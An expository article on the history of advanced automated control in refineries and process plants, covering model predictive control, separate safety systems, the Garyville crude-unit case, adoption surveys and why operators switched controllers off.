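# Why critical infrastructure operators resisted or embraced advanced automated control

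## What advanced automated control is and who can switch it off

Automatic control is the use of instruments and machinery to hold a physical process near chosen values without a person adjusting every valve or gate by hand. Refineries, power grids, nuclear plants, sewers, dams and railways all rely on it. In refineries and chemical plants, the discipline began to develop around 1920. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recounts that large chemical plants began with one person for each valve, which soon became impractical. Since 1959, the operators of such installations have also had to decide whether to let computers make decisions that staff used to make, such as how hard to run a furnace or when to open a sewer gate. Some adopted the computers and kept using them. Others refused, or bought the equipment and left it off, and a few came back to it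 years later.

According to Skogestad, engineers in process industries such as oil, chemicals and paper call control "advanced" if it goes beyond a single feedback loop with one measurement and one valve. The term covers both simple fixed rules from the 1940s and model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer repeatedly uses a model to forecast the process, works out the best series of moves within limits, and applies only the first move.

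### Up through the layers of a distillation column

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom through a heat exchanger called a reboiler. Vapour rises through a stack of trays, a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, and some of that liquid flows back down the column. Light product leaves at the top and heavy product at the bottom.

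The lowest layer consists of devices, such as a thermometer on one of the trays and a valve in the steam line. Basic control connects the two. A small controller compares the tray temperature with its target value, called the set point, and opens the steam valve further if the tray is too cool. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), compares this kind of feedback to driving by the rear-view mirror, because the correction comes only after the error. The usual algorithm bases the correction on the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. An estimated five billion control loops worldwide use it.

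A column has several such loops, and they disturb one another. Extra steam at the bottom also warms the trays near the top, where another loop responds by sending down more cold liquid, which cools the bottom again. Advanced control coordinates the loops. An MPC on the column usually sends new set points to the basic controllers about once a minute rather than moving the valves directly, while those controllers act every second or so.

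Operators pay for this control because it lets them reduce the operating margin, the distance between normal operation and a limit that the plant must not cross. Suppose the light product may contain at most 1 per cent of heavier material. If the impurity swings by 0.4 of a percentage point either way, the operator has to aim for 0.6 per cent, which uses extra steam. If better control cuts the swing to 0.1, the operator can aim for 0.9 per cent. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, trace this argument to Jacques Richalet and his colleagues, who described some of the first MPC installations in the 1970s. In their view, steadier control earned little unless the operator also moved the set point closer to the limit. For one refinery column they reported a gain of $150,000 a year from extra light product.

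In the textbook picture in Qin and Badgwell's survey, the advanced controller may have two levels of optimiser above it. Each unit has one that runs roughly every hour, and the whole plant has one that runs about once a day and chooses settings based on prices and demand. Skogestad writes that in practice industry usually has no automatic optimisation layer, and that people make those decisions or engineers build a crude version of them into the layer below.

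Set points are the only link between one layer and the next, which works as long as the lower layer responds much faster than the upper one. Skogestad's rule of thumb is a factor of at least four and preferably ten. A simple loop with response time τ closes a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the gap to a new set point after time t. At t = 4τ this is 98.2 per cent, so the loop has nearly settled before the next set point arrives. This arrangement lets an operator switch off an upper layer while the lower one keeps working.

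### Why the safety system stands apart

If the column's condenser fails while the steam keeps flowing, pressure climbs, and perhaps no change to the set points will bring it back down in time. A safety system with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve handles this by acting at a fixed limit, whatever the controller is doing.

In the process industries, the main standard for such systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Guidance issued with the first edition (IEC, 2003) places the trip point outside the normal operating range but short of the hazardous value. The designer must also state what action is enough. For a reboiler, cutting the steam to below 10 per cent of its flow within a minute may be enough, while other hazards require tight shut-off within seconds.

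IEC's first reason for separating the controller from the safety system is that a single fault could otherwise cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. On the column, this would happen if the two systems shared one steam valve and it stuck open. The other reasons have more to do with people. Engineers often change control systems and want to keep doing so. They can test and certify a safety system more easily when it is small and nobody can alter it by accident while reprogramming something else. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, repeats these reasons and adds cyber security. The standard was by then in its second edition, which IEC consolidated as *Functional safety* (2017).

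IEC also limits how much safety an owner may credit to the ordinary control system. Under the 2003 guidance, an owner who has not built that system to the safety standard may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a given hazard, which is about one failure in eleven years. The owner also may not claim that a protective function in that system cuts a risk by a factor of ten or more. These limits are the same however well the controller optimises. They probably helped advanced control, because an owner can try an unproven controller on the column without showing again that the column is safe, provided the new controller does not cause more upsets. IEC does warn that uncontrolled changes to the control system can make the safety system act more often.

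The two systems are less separate than they used to be. In older plants, each had its own network and workstation, and they often came from different suppliers. The 61508 Association describes a growing number of "integrated" plants, where the systems have their own processors but share a network and sometimes an engineer's workstation. It also describes a few "common" plants, where both systems run on the same processor. Suppliers disagree about whether sharing a processor is acceptable.

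### Advice, closed loop and the way back

The same software can run on the column in two ways. In advisory mode, it shows a recommended set point and the operator decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, it sends the new set point straight to the basic controllers. Plants use both modes. An MPC may run in closed loop every minute while the day's production plan reaches the control room as a message that someone reads and enters by hand. Advisory mode suits slow decisions better, because nobody can evaluate a dozen new recommendations a minute for a whole shift.

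Control-room operators are responsible for running the unit safely and can override an advanced controller at any moment, even when it is running in closed loop. They can also switch it off for individual variables. In the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, the controller handles a variable only if the operator has enabled it and its measurement is sound, so the controller on the column might be "on" while it governs only the top temperature.

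Two of the surveyed products switch themselves off immediately, without operator action, if a measurement that engineers have marked as critical fails. If a less important measurement fails, they keep running for a while, using the model's prediction in place of the missing reading. One of the two also switches off, with a warning, when it cannot calculate a way to stop a drifting quantity, such as the level in a tank, from drifting further.

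After any of these events, control passes to the fallback, which on the column is basic control. Each loop keeps its last set point until the operator chooses a new one by hand, as operators did before the MPC arrived. The plant earns a little less and the operator has more to do, but production continues. A controller is easy to accept when losing it does so little harm, but it is also easy to abandon.

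IEC's guidance allows safety systems to be bypassed during testing and suggests protecting the bypasses with key locks or passwords. The first part of the standard (IEC, 2003) requires the plant to document, review and approve any change beyond like-for-like replacement. It also requires the team that assesses the system to include at least one senior person from outside the project's design team.

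### Three meanings of "adopted"

Adopting advanced control can mean buying a controller, switching it on, or still using it years later. Adoption figures often count purchases. Qin and Badgwell, for example, counted applications that vendors reported to them, and a controller stays on a vendor's list after an operator turns it off.

Uptime, which engineers also call the service factor, measures the second meaning. It is the share of the plant's running time during which the advanced controller is on, so 6,000 hours out of 8,000 makes 75 per cent. Uptime is a far better guide than a sales count, but it can overstate how much the controller is doing. A controller still counts as on when half its variables are disabled, or when the operator has set its limits so tightly that it can hardly move anything. Careful plants therefore also track how many variables are stuck at a limit. *Model Predictive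 Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes this practice.

Long-term use is harder because the model's forecasts, though good in the first year, become poor as the feed changes, equipment wears and the plant alters how it operates. The person who has to repair the model often did not build it and seldom uses the software. Forbes and colleagues, who include engineers from the vendor Honeywell and the oil company Saudi Aramco, describe a shortage of people who can do this work and a growing dependence on vendors as a result.

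### Who decides, and what would explain the decision

The owner wants more output, better quality, fewer staff, fewer human errors and less downtime, which the trade magazine Control Global lists as the purposes of control. In the scheme that Forbes and colleagues set out, the owner's managers look at the controllers only every three to six months, while operators are on shift through the night. Operators gain some relief from constant adjustment, but they seldom share in the extra profit and have to explain any upset. Forbes and colleagues write that an operator who cannot follow the controller's moves may turn it off, possibly for the rest of the shift, or may hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem.

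Plant engineers fall between the two. Their reputations are tied to the controller, and they have to maintain it. Vendors earn money from selling the controller and then from its upkeep. A regulator gets none of the extra product and faces public criticism after a disaster, so it has a reason to be cautious. Insurers are less prominent, though they also pay for failures. A catalogue entry for the second edition of the safety standard, IEC (2016), mentions insurance alongside regulatory reviews as a use for evidence of compliance.

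With so many parties, a refusal can have several causes. Five candidates come up again and again: money, operator trust, accidents, liability and regulation.

If operators decide on financial grounds, uptake should be highest where the value of running closer to operating limits most exceeds the cost of building a model and keeping it accurate. The broad pattern fits. *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* (Badgwell and Qin, 2014) reports that the technology is most accepted in refining and chemicals, and Skogestad finds that other process industries adopted it much more slowly than people expected in the 1990s. A profitable controller left unused would count against this explanation.

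If operators' trust determines how much they use MPC, use should differ between crews with the same software, and training should increase it. Saudi Aramco, which runs more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, offers some support for this. Its engineers saw clearly better use where operators had taken basic training and talked regularly with the engineers. The comparison is fairer than most because the sites share an owner and an industry, but sites that train operators well probably also maintain their controllers well, and the engineers give no figures. Poor displays may also cause mistrust. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002), a study of how operators work with MPC, found that their displays relied on tables of numbers. If better displays increase uptime, the problem was the displays rather than automation itself.

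An accident explains a change only if the change came afterwards, the people in charge cited the accident, and similar installations without one did not change at the same time. Regulation is the easiest of the five to check because a rule has a date and a jurisdiction. If regulation is the cause, operators with similar equipment under different rules should behave differently. But a regulator may also permit a controller and require evidence so expensive that nobody applies, and then it makes little sense to ask whether regulation or money was the cause.

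Liability is the hardest reason to detect, because owners rarely publish their lawyers' advice. A strong sign would be an owner keeping a proven closed-loop system in advisory mode so that a named person is accountable for each decision. If owners under the same law and with similar exposure chose differently, some other factor affected their choices.

Many of the success stories come from people with something to sell. Richalet's $150,000 a year was the developers' own figure. Qin and Badgwell relied mainly on vendors' data, and by the time their survey appeared Badgwell worked for one of those vendors, Aspen Technology. The equipment maker ABB, writing about its own combined control and safety product, says that it "has proven that true integration is possible". Such accounts are good evidence that a system existed and worked at the start, but weak evidence that anyone was still using it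 five years later. Owners write fewer reports, and an engineer who championed a controller has reasons to describe it favorably. Failures are the least likely to be published, so it is hard to judge from published successes how often the controllers failed.

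## How refineries came to adopt model predictive control, 1959 to 2003

In March 1959 a computer began to run a unit at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) describes it as the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. The unit used a catalyst to join small gas molecules into heavier ones. The computer read 103 measurements and had 14 outputs, five of which moved the reactor feed valves directly, while the other nine adjusted the set points of conventional controllers. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry, *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas*, reports that operating efficiency rose and the cost of replacing catalyst fell, but it gives no figures.

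The supplier, Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, had worked on the US ballistic missile programme and wanted civilian customers. Two months before the Texaco start-up, the supplier's director of engineering published a guide for them, *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959). He priced a system at $200,000 to $300,000, including engineering and changes to instruments. His rule of thumb was to multiply the value that a process added to its raw materials each year by the largest percentage improvement expected. If the result was at least half the price of the system, the computer would pay for itself within two years. A $300,000 system with an expected improvement of 3 per cent therefore needed a process that added at least $5 million a year, which ruled out most small plants.

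Phister planned for computer failures. The computer would adjust the set points of the existing pneumatic controllers, which run on compressed air. If it stopped, those controllers would hold their last settings while the operator took over. He expected this to happen every couple of months, so operators had to keep practising for it. A new system would also start in advisory mode, printing recommendations for days or weeks. Once the staff trusted it, engineers would connect its outputs to the controllers one at a time. Some plants stayed in advisory mode. At Standard Oil of California's El Segundo refinery, the computer gave the operator information to act on, according to a 1962 photograph caption in the online archive Calisphere.

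Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) went further at its soda ash works in Fleetwood, England. From November 1962, a Ferranti computer there read 224 measurements and ran 98 control loops without conventional controllers in between. Engineers called this direct digital control. News of the project had already prompted the chemical company Monsanto to try it on an ethylene unit in Texas, where a three-month trial began in March 1962. Cost was part of the appeal, because each extra conventional loop needed another controller, while a computer could take on more loops cheaply. Engineers could also change the computer's program without rewiring.

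Direct digital control also removed the fallback. Bennett writes that many early users kept conventional controllers on their critical loops, with a switch that brought them in if the computer missed an update. Instrument makers encouraged this because it protected their sales. Sources differ on how long the Fleetwood system lasted. Bennett gives three years, while the Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* lists it as installed from 1962 to 1969. A recollection published by Our Computer Heritage, a history of British computing, describes an experiment that ran for a few years until the plant closed.

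Phister predicted that within about ten years a modern refinery would have a computer on every process unit. Sales grew quickly, and by 1965 industry was using more than 1,000 digital computers for control. Customers adopted computers fastest where they could see the savings. The trade article *Industrial Process Control The Role of Computers* (1963) describes a steel company that raised the share of its strip within tolerance from 37 to 85 per cent with an analogue system, then to 94 per cent with a digital computer. Other customers told suppliers that they were in business to make chemicals or steel, "not only to advance technology".

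### Why the first optimisers stalled

Most of the early computers calculated the best steady settings for a plant. Engineers next wanted to steer the plant along the most profitable path while it was starting up or recovering from a disturbance. Mathematicians had recently worked out how to calculate the best path for rockets. Bennett writes that the models of refineries and chemical plants were too inaccurate for this, and that engineers struggled to express their goals as a single quantity to optimise. Even with a good model, the method produced a controller about as complicated as the process itself, which was too much for the computers of the time. In 1964 Theodore Williams of Monsanto forecast that chemical plants would not have this kind of optimisation before 1972.

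Qin and Badgwell add some reasons specific to process plants. The most profitable operating point usually lies where several limits meet, and the theory of the 1960s largely left limits out. Aerospace engineers could afford to derive an accurate model from physics, but refinery units differed from one another, and a single unit seldom justified the expense. Many plant engineers and instrument technicians had never encountered the theory, or thought it impractical. Qin and Badgwell suspect that this last reason mattered most.

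Two groups got round these problems at about the same time. Engineers at Shell Oil first used their method, dynamic matrix control, in 1973 and published it in 1979. In France, Jacques Richalet and his colleagues first described a similar method in 1976, and its vendor, Adersa, also dates its first application to 1973. Both groups measured how the plant responded to changes instead of deriving its behaviour from chemistry and physics. A 1967 textbook had already clearly described the idea of planning ahead, acting briefly and planning again, but these two groups made it work on operating plants.

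Richalet's group first applied its method to a refinery column, a steam generator at a power station and a PVC plant, where it reported energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns. Shell began with furnaces and catalytic crackers, which break heavy oil into lighter products. By 1980 it had finished four cracker projects and had two more under way.

### How the calculation works

An MPC project starts with a plant test. Engineers change one manipulated variable, an input the controller can adjust, such as a steam flow. They record how the controlled variables respond, which are the measurements the controller must hold at a set point or keep within limits. In the projects that Qin and Badgwell describe, engineers make 8 to 15 step changes to each manipulated variable, and the test runs day and night for 5 to 15 days. Nobody may retune the basic controllers during the test, because the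 model will describe the plant and those controllers together. Operators may still intervene to prevent trouble.

The test gives a step-response model, which for each pair of variables is a list of typically 30 to 120 numbers, s₁ to s_N. If the steam flow rises by one unit and stays there, s₁ is the change in temperature after one time step, s₂ the change after two, and s_N the final change.

The controller then assumes that effects add up: a step twice as large has twice the effect, and the effects of successive steps can be summed. If u is the steam flow, Δu a change in it and k the present time step, the forecast temperature j steps ahead is

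y(k+j) = s₁Δu(k+j−1) + s₂Δu(k+j−2) + … + s_{N−1}Δu(k+j−N+1) + s_N u(k+j−N)

with everything measured from a steady starting point. The last term covers all changes old enough to have had their full effect. Some of the Δu values are in the past and fixed. The others are future moves, which the controller can choose.

It chooses the moves that minimise

Σ (set point − forecast)² + λ Σ (Δu)²

without breaking the limits on valves and measurements. The first sum penalises missing the target and the second penalises large moves. A bigger λ makes the controller gentler, and also more tolerant of a poor model. Shell's original version had no systematic way to handle limits. In 1983 its engineers rewrote the problem as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that commercial software could already solve reliably, with the limits written in as inequalities.

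The controller sends only the first move to the plant. At the next time step it compares the new measurement with what the model predicted, adds the difference to all its later forecasts, and makes a new plan.

Suppose that an extra tonne of steam per hour warms a tray in a distillation column by 1 °C after one minute and by 2 °C from the second minute on. The tray is at 140 °C and the set point is 148 °C. The steam flow may change by at most 3 tonnes per hour in any minute. The controller looks three minutes ahead and plans two moves, with λ equal to 1.

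| Minute | Measured (°C) | Correction (°C) | Forecast for the next three minutes with no new move (°C) | Planned moves (t/h) | Move applied (t/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 0 | 140, 140, 140 | +3, then +1 | +3 |
| 1 | 142 | −1 | 145, 145, 145 | +1.5, then 0 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 146.5 | −1 | 148, 148, 148 | 0, then 0 | 0 |

At minute 0, the best plan is to add 3 tonnes of steam and then 1. The forecast temperatures are 143, 147 and 148 °C. The squared errors are 25, 1 and 0, and the squared moves are 9 and 1, for a total score of 36. Adding 3 tonnes and then nothing would score 42. Without the limit on steam changes, the controller would add 4 tonnes at once and score 32.

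A minute later the tray is at 142 °C instead of the predicted 143 °C, perhaps because colder feed has arrived. The controller lowers its later forecasts by 1 °C. The first move will still raise the tray by another 3 °C, to 145 °C, so the controller adds 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 1. At minute 2 the forecast is 148 °C with no further moves, and the tray reaches that temperature at minute 3. Under the original plan, it would have settled at 147 °C.

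The correction assumes that whatever caused the error will continue unchanged. In a stable process, the correction removes any lasting gap between the temperature and its set point. Most products used it, although Qin and Badgwell criticise it as slow to counter disturbances that enter upstream.

In larger problems, the controller sometimes could not satisfy every limit at once. By the late 1980s vendors were letting engineers rank the limits so that it would drop the least important first. Instrument failures also sometimes left a combination of measurements that nobody had planned for. In one published simulation of a catalytic cracker, the oxygen analyser failed, leaving the controller with two temperatures that responded almost identically to every adjustment it could make. A built-in check made it control only one of them. When the engineers disabled the check, the controller made large,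 erratic moves to control both.

### What a steadier process is worth

Richalet argued that reducing the variation in a measurement lets operators move its set point closer to a limit. Suppose that a measurement must stay below 100 and that the operator keeps a margin of two standard deviations. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings vary, is 2, the target is 100 − 2 × 2 = 96. If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 1, the target can rise to 98.

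If the swings follow a bell curve, the measurement exceeds 100 about 2.3 per cent of the time in both cases, so the owner gains two units without exceeding the limit more often. If the measurement is the load on a furnace and production rises in proportion, the same equipment makes about 2 per cent more product.

Most commercial controllers included a small optimiser that adjusted the targets automatically. Engineers entered product values and energy costs, and the optimiser searched for the most profitable settings within the limits. Shell's engineers reported that their 1983 version was especially profitable with an optimiser because it could move the plant smoothly from one set of limits to another.

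### The Garyville crude unit

In the autumn of 1995, work began on a model predictive controller for the crude unit at Marathon Ashland's refinery in Garyville, Louisiana. The unit makes the first separation of crude oil into fractions and could process 255,000 barrels a day. Robertson, Meziou and Murphy (1998) describe the project in *Crude-unit control system pays off at Louisiana refinery*. Murphy worked for the refinery and the other two for Aspen Technology, which bought the controller's supplier, DMC Corporation, during the project.

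The refinery assigned a senior operator, the unit's process engineer and two control engineers to work with the supplier. The operator advised on which limits were likely to matter and how the screens should look. The process engineer dealt with safe operating limits and how the unit made money. The control engineers worked on the project from the first tests to commissioning, so they already knew the controller when they had to maintain it.

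The team built the model from step tests. The finished controller had 29 manipulated variables and 59 controlled variables, many of them limits that mattered only under certain conditions. Laboratory results came too slowly to use for control, so the controller used other measurements to estimate several product qualities, such as the flash point of kerosene (the temperature at which its vapour can ignite).

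The controller went into service in early March 1996. By 14 March an internal bulletin reported that the pressure at the top of the crude column had fallen from 10–12 pounds per square inch to 6–8. Oil boils more easily at lower pressure, so more of it left the column as valuable products. The yield of gas oil, which the refinery could turn into transport fuel, rose by about 0.75 per cent, and less oil was left as heavy residue.

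Switching between two grades of kerosene also became faster. Operators switching by hand were usually too cautious at first, making less than half of the required change, and then waited for laboratory results before adjusting again. They usually finished within one 12-hour shift, while the controller needed one to two hours. Robertson and colleagues value the faster switching at $200,000 a year, although their plotted comparison covers only three manual and three automatic switches.

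They put the total benefit at $3.6 million a year, or about 4.1 cents per barrel, with a payback of around a month, whereas Phister had hoped for payback within two years. They don't give the project's cost, but a one-month payback implies about $300,000, and their statement that the system had paid for itself more than 40 times in two and a half years implies less than $225,000. Either way, the cost was close to what Phister had quoted in 1959, though the dollar was worth far less by then.

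These are the supplier's and the refinery's own estimates, and they compare the unit before and after the project, with no similar unit for comparison. They also leave out some benefits. Staff agreed that keeping the crude rate up to plan was one of the largest, but nobody could easily put a dollar value on it because the refinery chose that rate for the whole site. Robertson and colleagues say that in such projects, people who know the unit typically see many improvements but can put a dollar figure on only two or three.

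The controller's record of use is harder to dispute. Over 22 months its monthly average uptime never fell below 97.5 per cent, while the crude rate varied from 160,000 to 247,000 barrels a day and a heater cleaning changed which limits mattered. Its screens also highlighted the limits that were holding production back and estimated what relaxing each one would be worth, and operators often consulted these figures. After a study on the controller's simulator, the refinery raised one of its pressure limits.

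Robertson and colleagues attribute the high uptime to careful design, steady maintenance and training. Every console operator took a six-hour class, which the refinery recorded for newcomers, and an engineer was always available to fix small problems. At plants that neglected such problems, operators often switched the controllers off.

### Counting the controllers

In mid-1999, Qin and Badgwell asked vendors how many MPC applications they had completed. The vendors reported 4,542 that used linear models, in which the effects of separate inputs add up, and 93 that used nonlinear ones. The total was roughly double that of their previous survey, in 1995.

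| Industry | Linear MPC applications, mid-1999 |
|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 |
| Petrochemicals | 550 |
| Chemicals | 144 |
| Pulp and paper | 68 |
| Food processing | 51 |
| Furnaces | 45 |
| Mining and metals | 37 |
| Polymers | 17 |
| Utilities | 14 |
| Aerospace and defence | 13 |
| Air and gas | 10 |
| Automotive | 7 |
| Unclassified | 1,601 |

Refining made up 67 per cent of the applications that vendors assigned to an industry, and refining and petrochemicals together made up 86 per cent. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, a set of slides on the same survey, give 67 per cent for the two together, which does not match their own table. The third of applications that vendors did not classify could raise or lower these shares, since Shell's 450 were probably mostly in refining and petrochemicals, while Adersa's 1,045 included many small controllers built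 into other equipment.

The counts are also rough because each vendor decided for itself what counted as one application, which could be a single controller for a whole chemical plant or a car engine controller of which the customer sold thousands. The largest application, on a plant making olefins (the raw materials for many plastics), had 603 controlled variables and 283 manipulated ones. The survey also left out systems that companies such as ExxonMobil and DuPont had installed themselves under licence, and those that Eastman Chemical had developed in-house. Qin and Badgwell intended the numbers only as a guide to the relative use of MPC in different industries, and refining's lead is large enough to remain despite most of these problems.

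Lu (2014), an engineer at the vendor Honeywell, put the number of MPCs across all industries at close to 10,000 in the presentation *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control*. He estimated the benefits of these and of more than 100 plant-wide optimisers at $10 billion. That averages about $1 million per controller over its whole life, while Garyville reported $3.6 million a year. The difference may mean that Lu's total is too low, but more likely companies publish their best projects.

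In about 2013 the consultant Mark Darby told McMillan and Weiner, in *Model Predictive Control*, that refineries and petrochemical plants had about 60 per cent of the technology's applications, though he did not say how he arrived at the figure. Other industries seem to have been catching up.

### Why refineries went first

The obvious explanation for adoption is profit, which depended largely on the size of the unit. At Garyville, a gain of 4 cents a barrel was enough to repay the project in a month. With the same project cost and gain per barrel, a unit a tenth the size would take about ten months, and one a hundredth the size about eight years. A smaller unit would need a smaller controller, but engineers would still have to test the plant, build a model and train the operators.

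Refiners also found the gains fairly easy to measure, because they knew the price of each product and how much of it they were making. This was easier than in many industries, but never exact. Qin and Badgwell included how to estimate the benefits of a control system in their list of the questions practitioners most wanted answered.

A first trial was less risky because the safety system was separate and operators could easily return to basic control. Phister had counted on the same kind of fallback in 1959, and many plants that tried direct digital control kept conventional controllers as backup for the computer on their critical loops.

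Refineries could also make these decisions on their own. In the published account of Garyville, the refinery and its supplier chose the limits, tested the plant and closed the loop in about half a year, and no outside body had to approve the software. A one-month payback would have mattered much less if a regulator had first demanded a year of evidence.

Chemical plants had the same layers of control as refineries, could return to basic control just as easily and were largely free to choose their own software, yet they had only 144 linear applications in 1999, against refining's 1,985. Safety systems, the option of returning to basic control and freedom from approval probably made adoption possible across the process industries, but they cannot explain why refineries were so far ahead. Access to the technology was not enough to explain it either. Richalet's group controlled a power station's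 steam generator in the 1970s, yet 25 years later vendors listed just 21 applications at utilities, linear and nonlinear together.

### Why other process industries lagged

DuPont's experience helps to explain the gap. Schnelle and Richards surveyed the company's reactors in 1986 and again 25 years later, in *Perspectives on Industrial Reactor Control 2*. The second survey lists ten types of reactor that DuPont ran with MPC, none of which had used it in 1986. The company had relied on hand-built combinations of simple controllers, and some of the reactors had lacked even those.

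Most of DuPont's MPCs were small, with no more than five manipulated variables and seven controlled ones. Schnelle and Richards insist that all of them were valuable, but a controller that can coordinate dozens of variables has less advantage over simple controllers on a small problem. Darby similarly observed that chemical companies with strong expertise in conventional control often used it instead of MPC. He said MPC was nearly ten times as common as the hand-built alternative in refineries and petrochemical plants, but was only approaching parity with it in speciality chemicals.

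Measurement was another obstacle. DuPont's reactors often had no continuous reading of the quality that mattered most, so operators waited for laboratory results. An MPC controller can adjust the process between samples if it has a good estimate of the quality, as Garyville's did for kerosene, but someone has to develop the estimate and keep checking it against laboratory results.

The most profitable operating point for a DuPont reactor was often close to the point where a safety interlock would shut it down. Because a shutdown was costly, operators were reluctant to give up the last of their operating margin. A refiner who slightly overshoots a product specification usually has a tank of off-specification product to deal with, which costs less than a shutdown.

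Linear model predictive control suited refineries better than polymer plants because a linear model works well when a plant runs continuously and stays near one operating point. Polymer plants often change from one grade to another, and during a change the same adjustment to an input can have quite different effects. Vendors eventually sold nonlinear controllers, and of the 93 that Qin and Badgwell counted, 43 were in chemicals and polymers and 13 were in refining. The nonlinear controllers were usually smaller and needed more test data, and there was no systematic way to build their models. Model predictive control reached batch processes, which never settle at a steady state, even later.

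Staffing was another constraint. Schnelle and Richards write that control engineers were becoming a critical bottleneck at DuPont's sites, and that technology was not viable if the site could not support it. Large companies could share specialists among many plants, which may be why Darby found them more likely to consider MPC. He also said that success was nearly universal at some plants and uneven elsewhere, and that managers had to keep paying for training, expertise and improvements to basic control.

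DuPont used MPC more as the software became cheaper, easier to maintain, and better at estimating product quality between laboratory samples. The company settled on two suppliers and had central specialists assess each project's value before installation. It also tried expert systems for running plants and neural networks for estimating missing measurements, but neither was widely adopted. Schnelle and Richards found that models fitted to data had predicted less well than people first hoped.

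## Why control-room operators switched the controllers off, 1983 onwards

At Garyville, the controller's monthly uptime never fell below 97.5 per cent. Most controllers had lower uptime. A survey reported by Shell found an average of 86 per cent for advanced controllers, and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon found 77 per cent. In a plant that runs 8,000 hours a year, the controller would be off for 1,120 hours at the first average and 1,840 hours at the second.

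Both figures appear in *Best practices improve control system performance*, an Oil & Gas Journal article by David Shook of Matrikon, which sold software for monitoring controllers. He took them from a piece by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren in the spring 2002 issue of *Petroleum Technology Quarterly*, so they describe plants around 2000. Shook also wrote that MPCs and plant-wide optimisers commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, and that within five years the owner often starts a similar project. His source was a paper that Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling gave at an AIChE meeting in 2003. Shook's claim is an estimate of what commonly happens, so it is weaker evidence than a measured average.

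Shook gives a gloomier breakdown. He says 25 per cent of applications fail within months of start-up, and another 40 per cent fail within about three years because they get too little support and no monitoring. A further 25 per cent keep running with reduced benefits. Only 10 per cent, those with adequate support and online monitoring, deliver increasing benefits. He gives no source for these percentages, and his company sold online monitoring. They are also hard to reconcile with the surveys. If 65 per cent of controllers were permanently off after three years, average uptime among controllers older than that could not exceed 35 per cent. Either the surveys left out abandoned controllers, or many of Shook's failures were still switched on but producing little benefit.

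Some controllers stayed on while their value faded. One engineer told the trade magazine Control that after he and his colleagues left their plant, the systems they had installed stayed online but the benefits became harder to recognise. If a controller that once ran all the time now runs 80 per cent of the time and delivers half its original total value, it delivers value at only 62.5 per cent of the original rate while it is running.

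Later publications describe the same problem but rarely measure it. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 Japanese survey in which 33 per cent of MPC users said that responding to a decline in performance was a major problem. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes operators who return to old habits within months of the vendor leaving, until eventually nobody remembers the controller. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) still reports that operators disable controllers they do not understand or trust. None of these publications gives a more recent average for uptime.

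### Bainbridge's argument

Twenty years before Shook's article, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued that automation would leave operators with a harder job. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Designers consider operators unreliable and automate whatever they know how to automate. Operators get the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
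2. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens. Experiments found that attention flags after about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails.
3. Skill fades without practice. Operators who only watch also have less chance to learn how the process responds to them.
4. Anyone taking over needs to know what the process is doing at that moment, and it takes time to find out.
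5. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they are out of practice.
6. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check its decisions. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which people seldom have to take over, may need the greatest investment in training.

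Some evidence supports the premise about skill. In Hebert's *Under the Hood with MPC* (2012), Richard McCormick of the engineering firm Mick Automation says that operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move things once the MPC is out of service. He thought realistic simulators were the best remedy, but too expensive for most plants and hard to maintain. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task at several levels of automation, with occasional failures. While the automation was working, people performed best when it carried out the actions for them, but those who had been relieved of these actions recovered less well after a failure.

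Operators' boredom has probably got worse since 1983. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) treats long stretches of monitoring as a new challenge in highly automated plants.

The argument applies less fully to MPC, which can fall back on basic control, than to a system with no fallback. Bainbridge was also mainly worried about operators taking over badly, whereas low controller uptime includes many hours when nothing was wrong with the plant. Still, her premises suggest why an operator might switch off a working controller. Running the unit by hand keeps skills fresh, and Bainbridge suggested some hands-on control in every shift. It is also uncomfortable to be responsible for decisions that one cannot check.

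Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite failings in *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that nobody catches its mistakes. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, often after too many false alarms. Forbes and colleagues describe operators who show both failings, either turning the MPC off or leaving everything to it. Low uptime is a sign of disuse, but the operators may have had good reason to turn the controller off.

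### What researchers saw in refineries

*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) draws on visits to more than five refineries and over a week of formal observation. It describes a catalytic cracker in which a basic control loop held the reaction temperature by adding hot catalyst whenever the temperature fell. When a blower failed, the unit lost half of its combustion air and the temperature dropped. The loop had no information about the air supply, so it added catalyst, which upset the balance further and lowered the temperature again. The plant's official procedure was to enter an abnormally low set point so that the loop would stop adding catalyst, a trick Krebsbach and Musliner call a "foolie". To use it, operators had to predict how the controller would go wrong.

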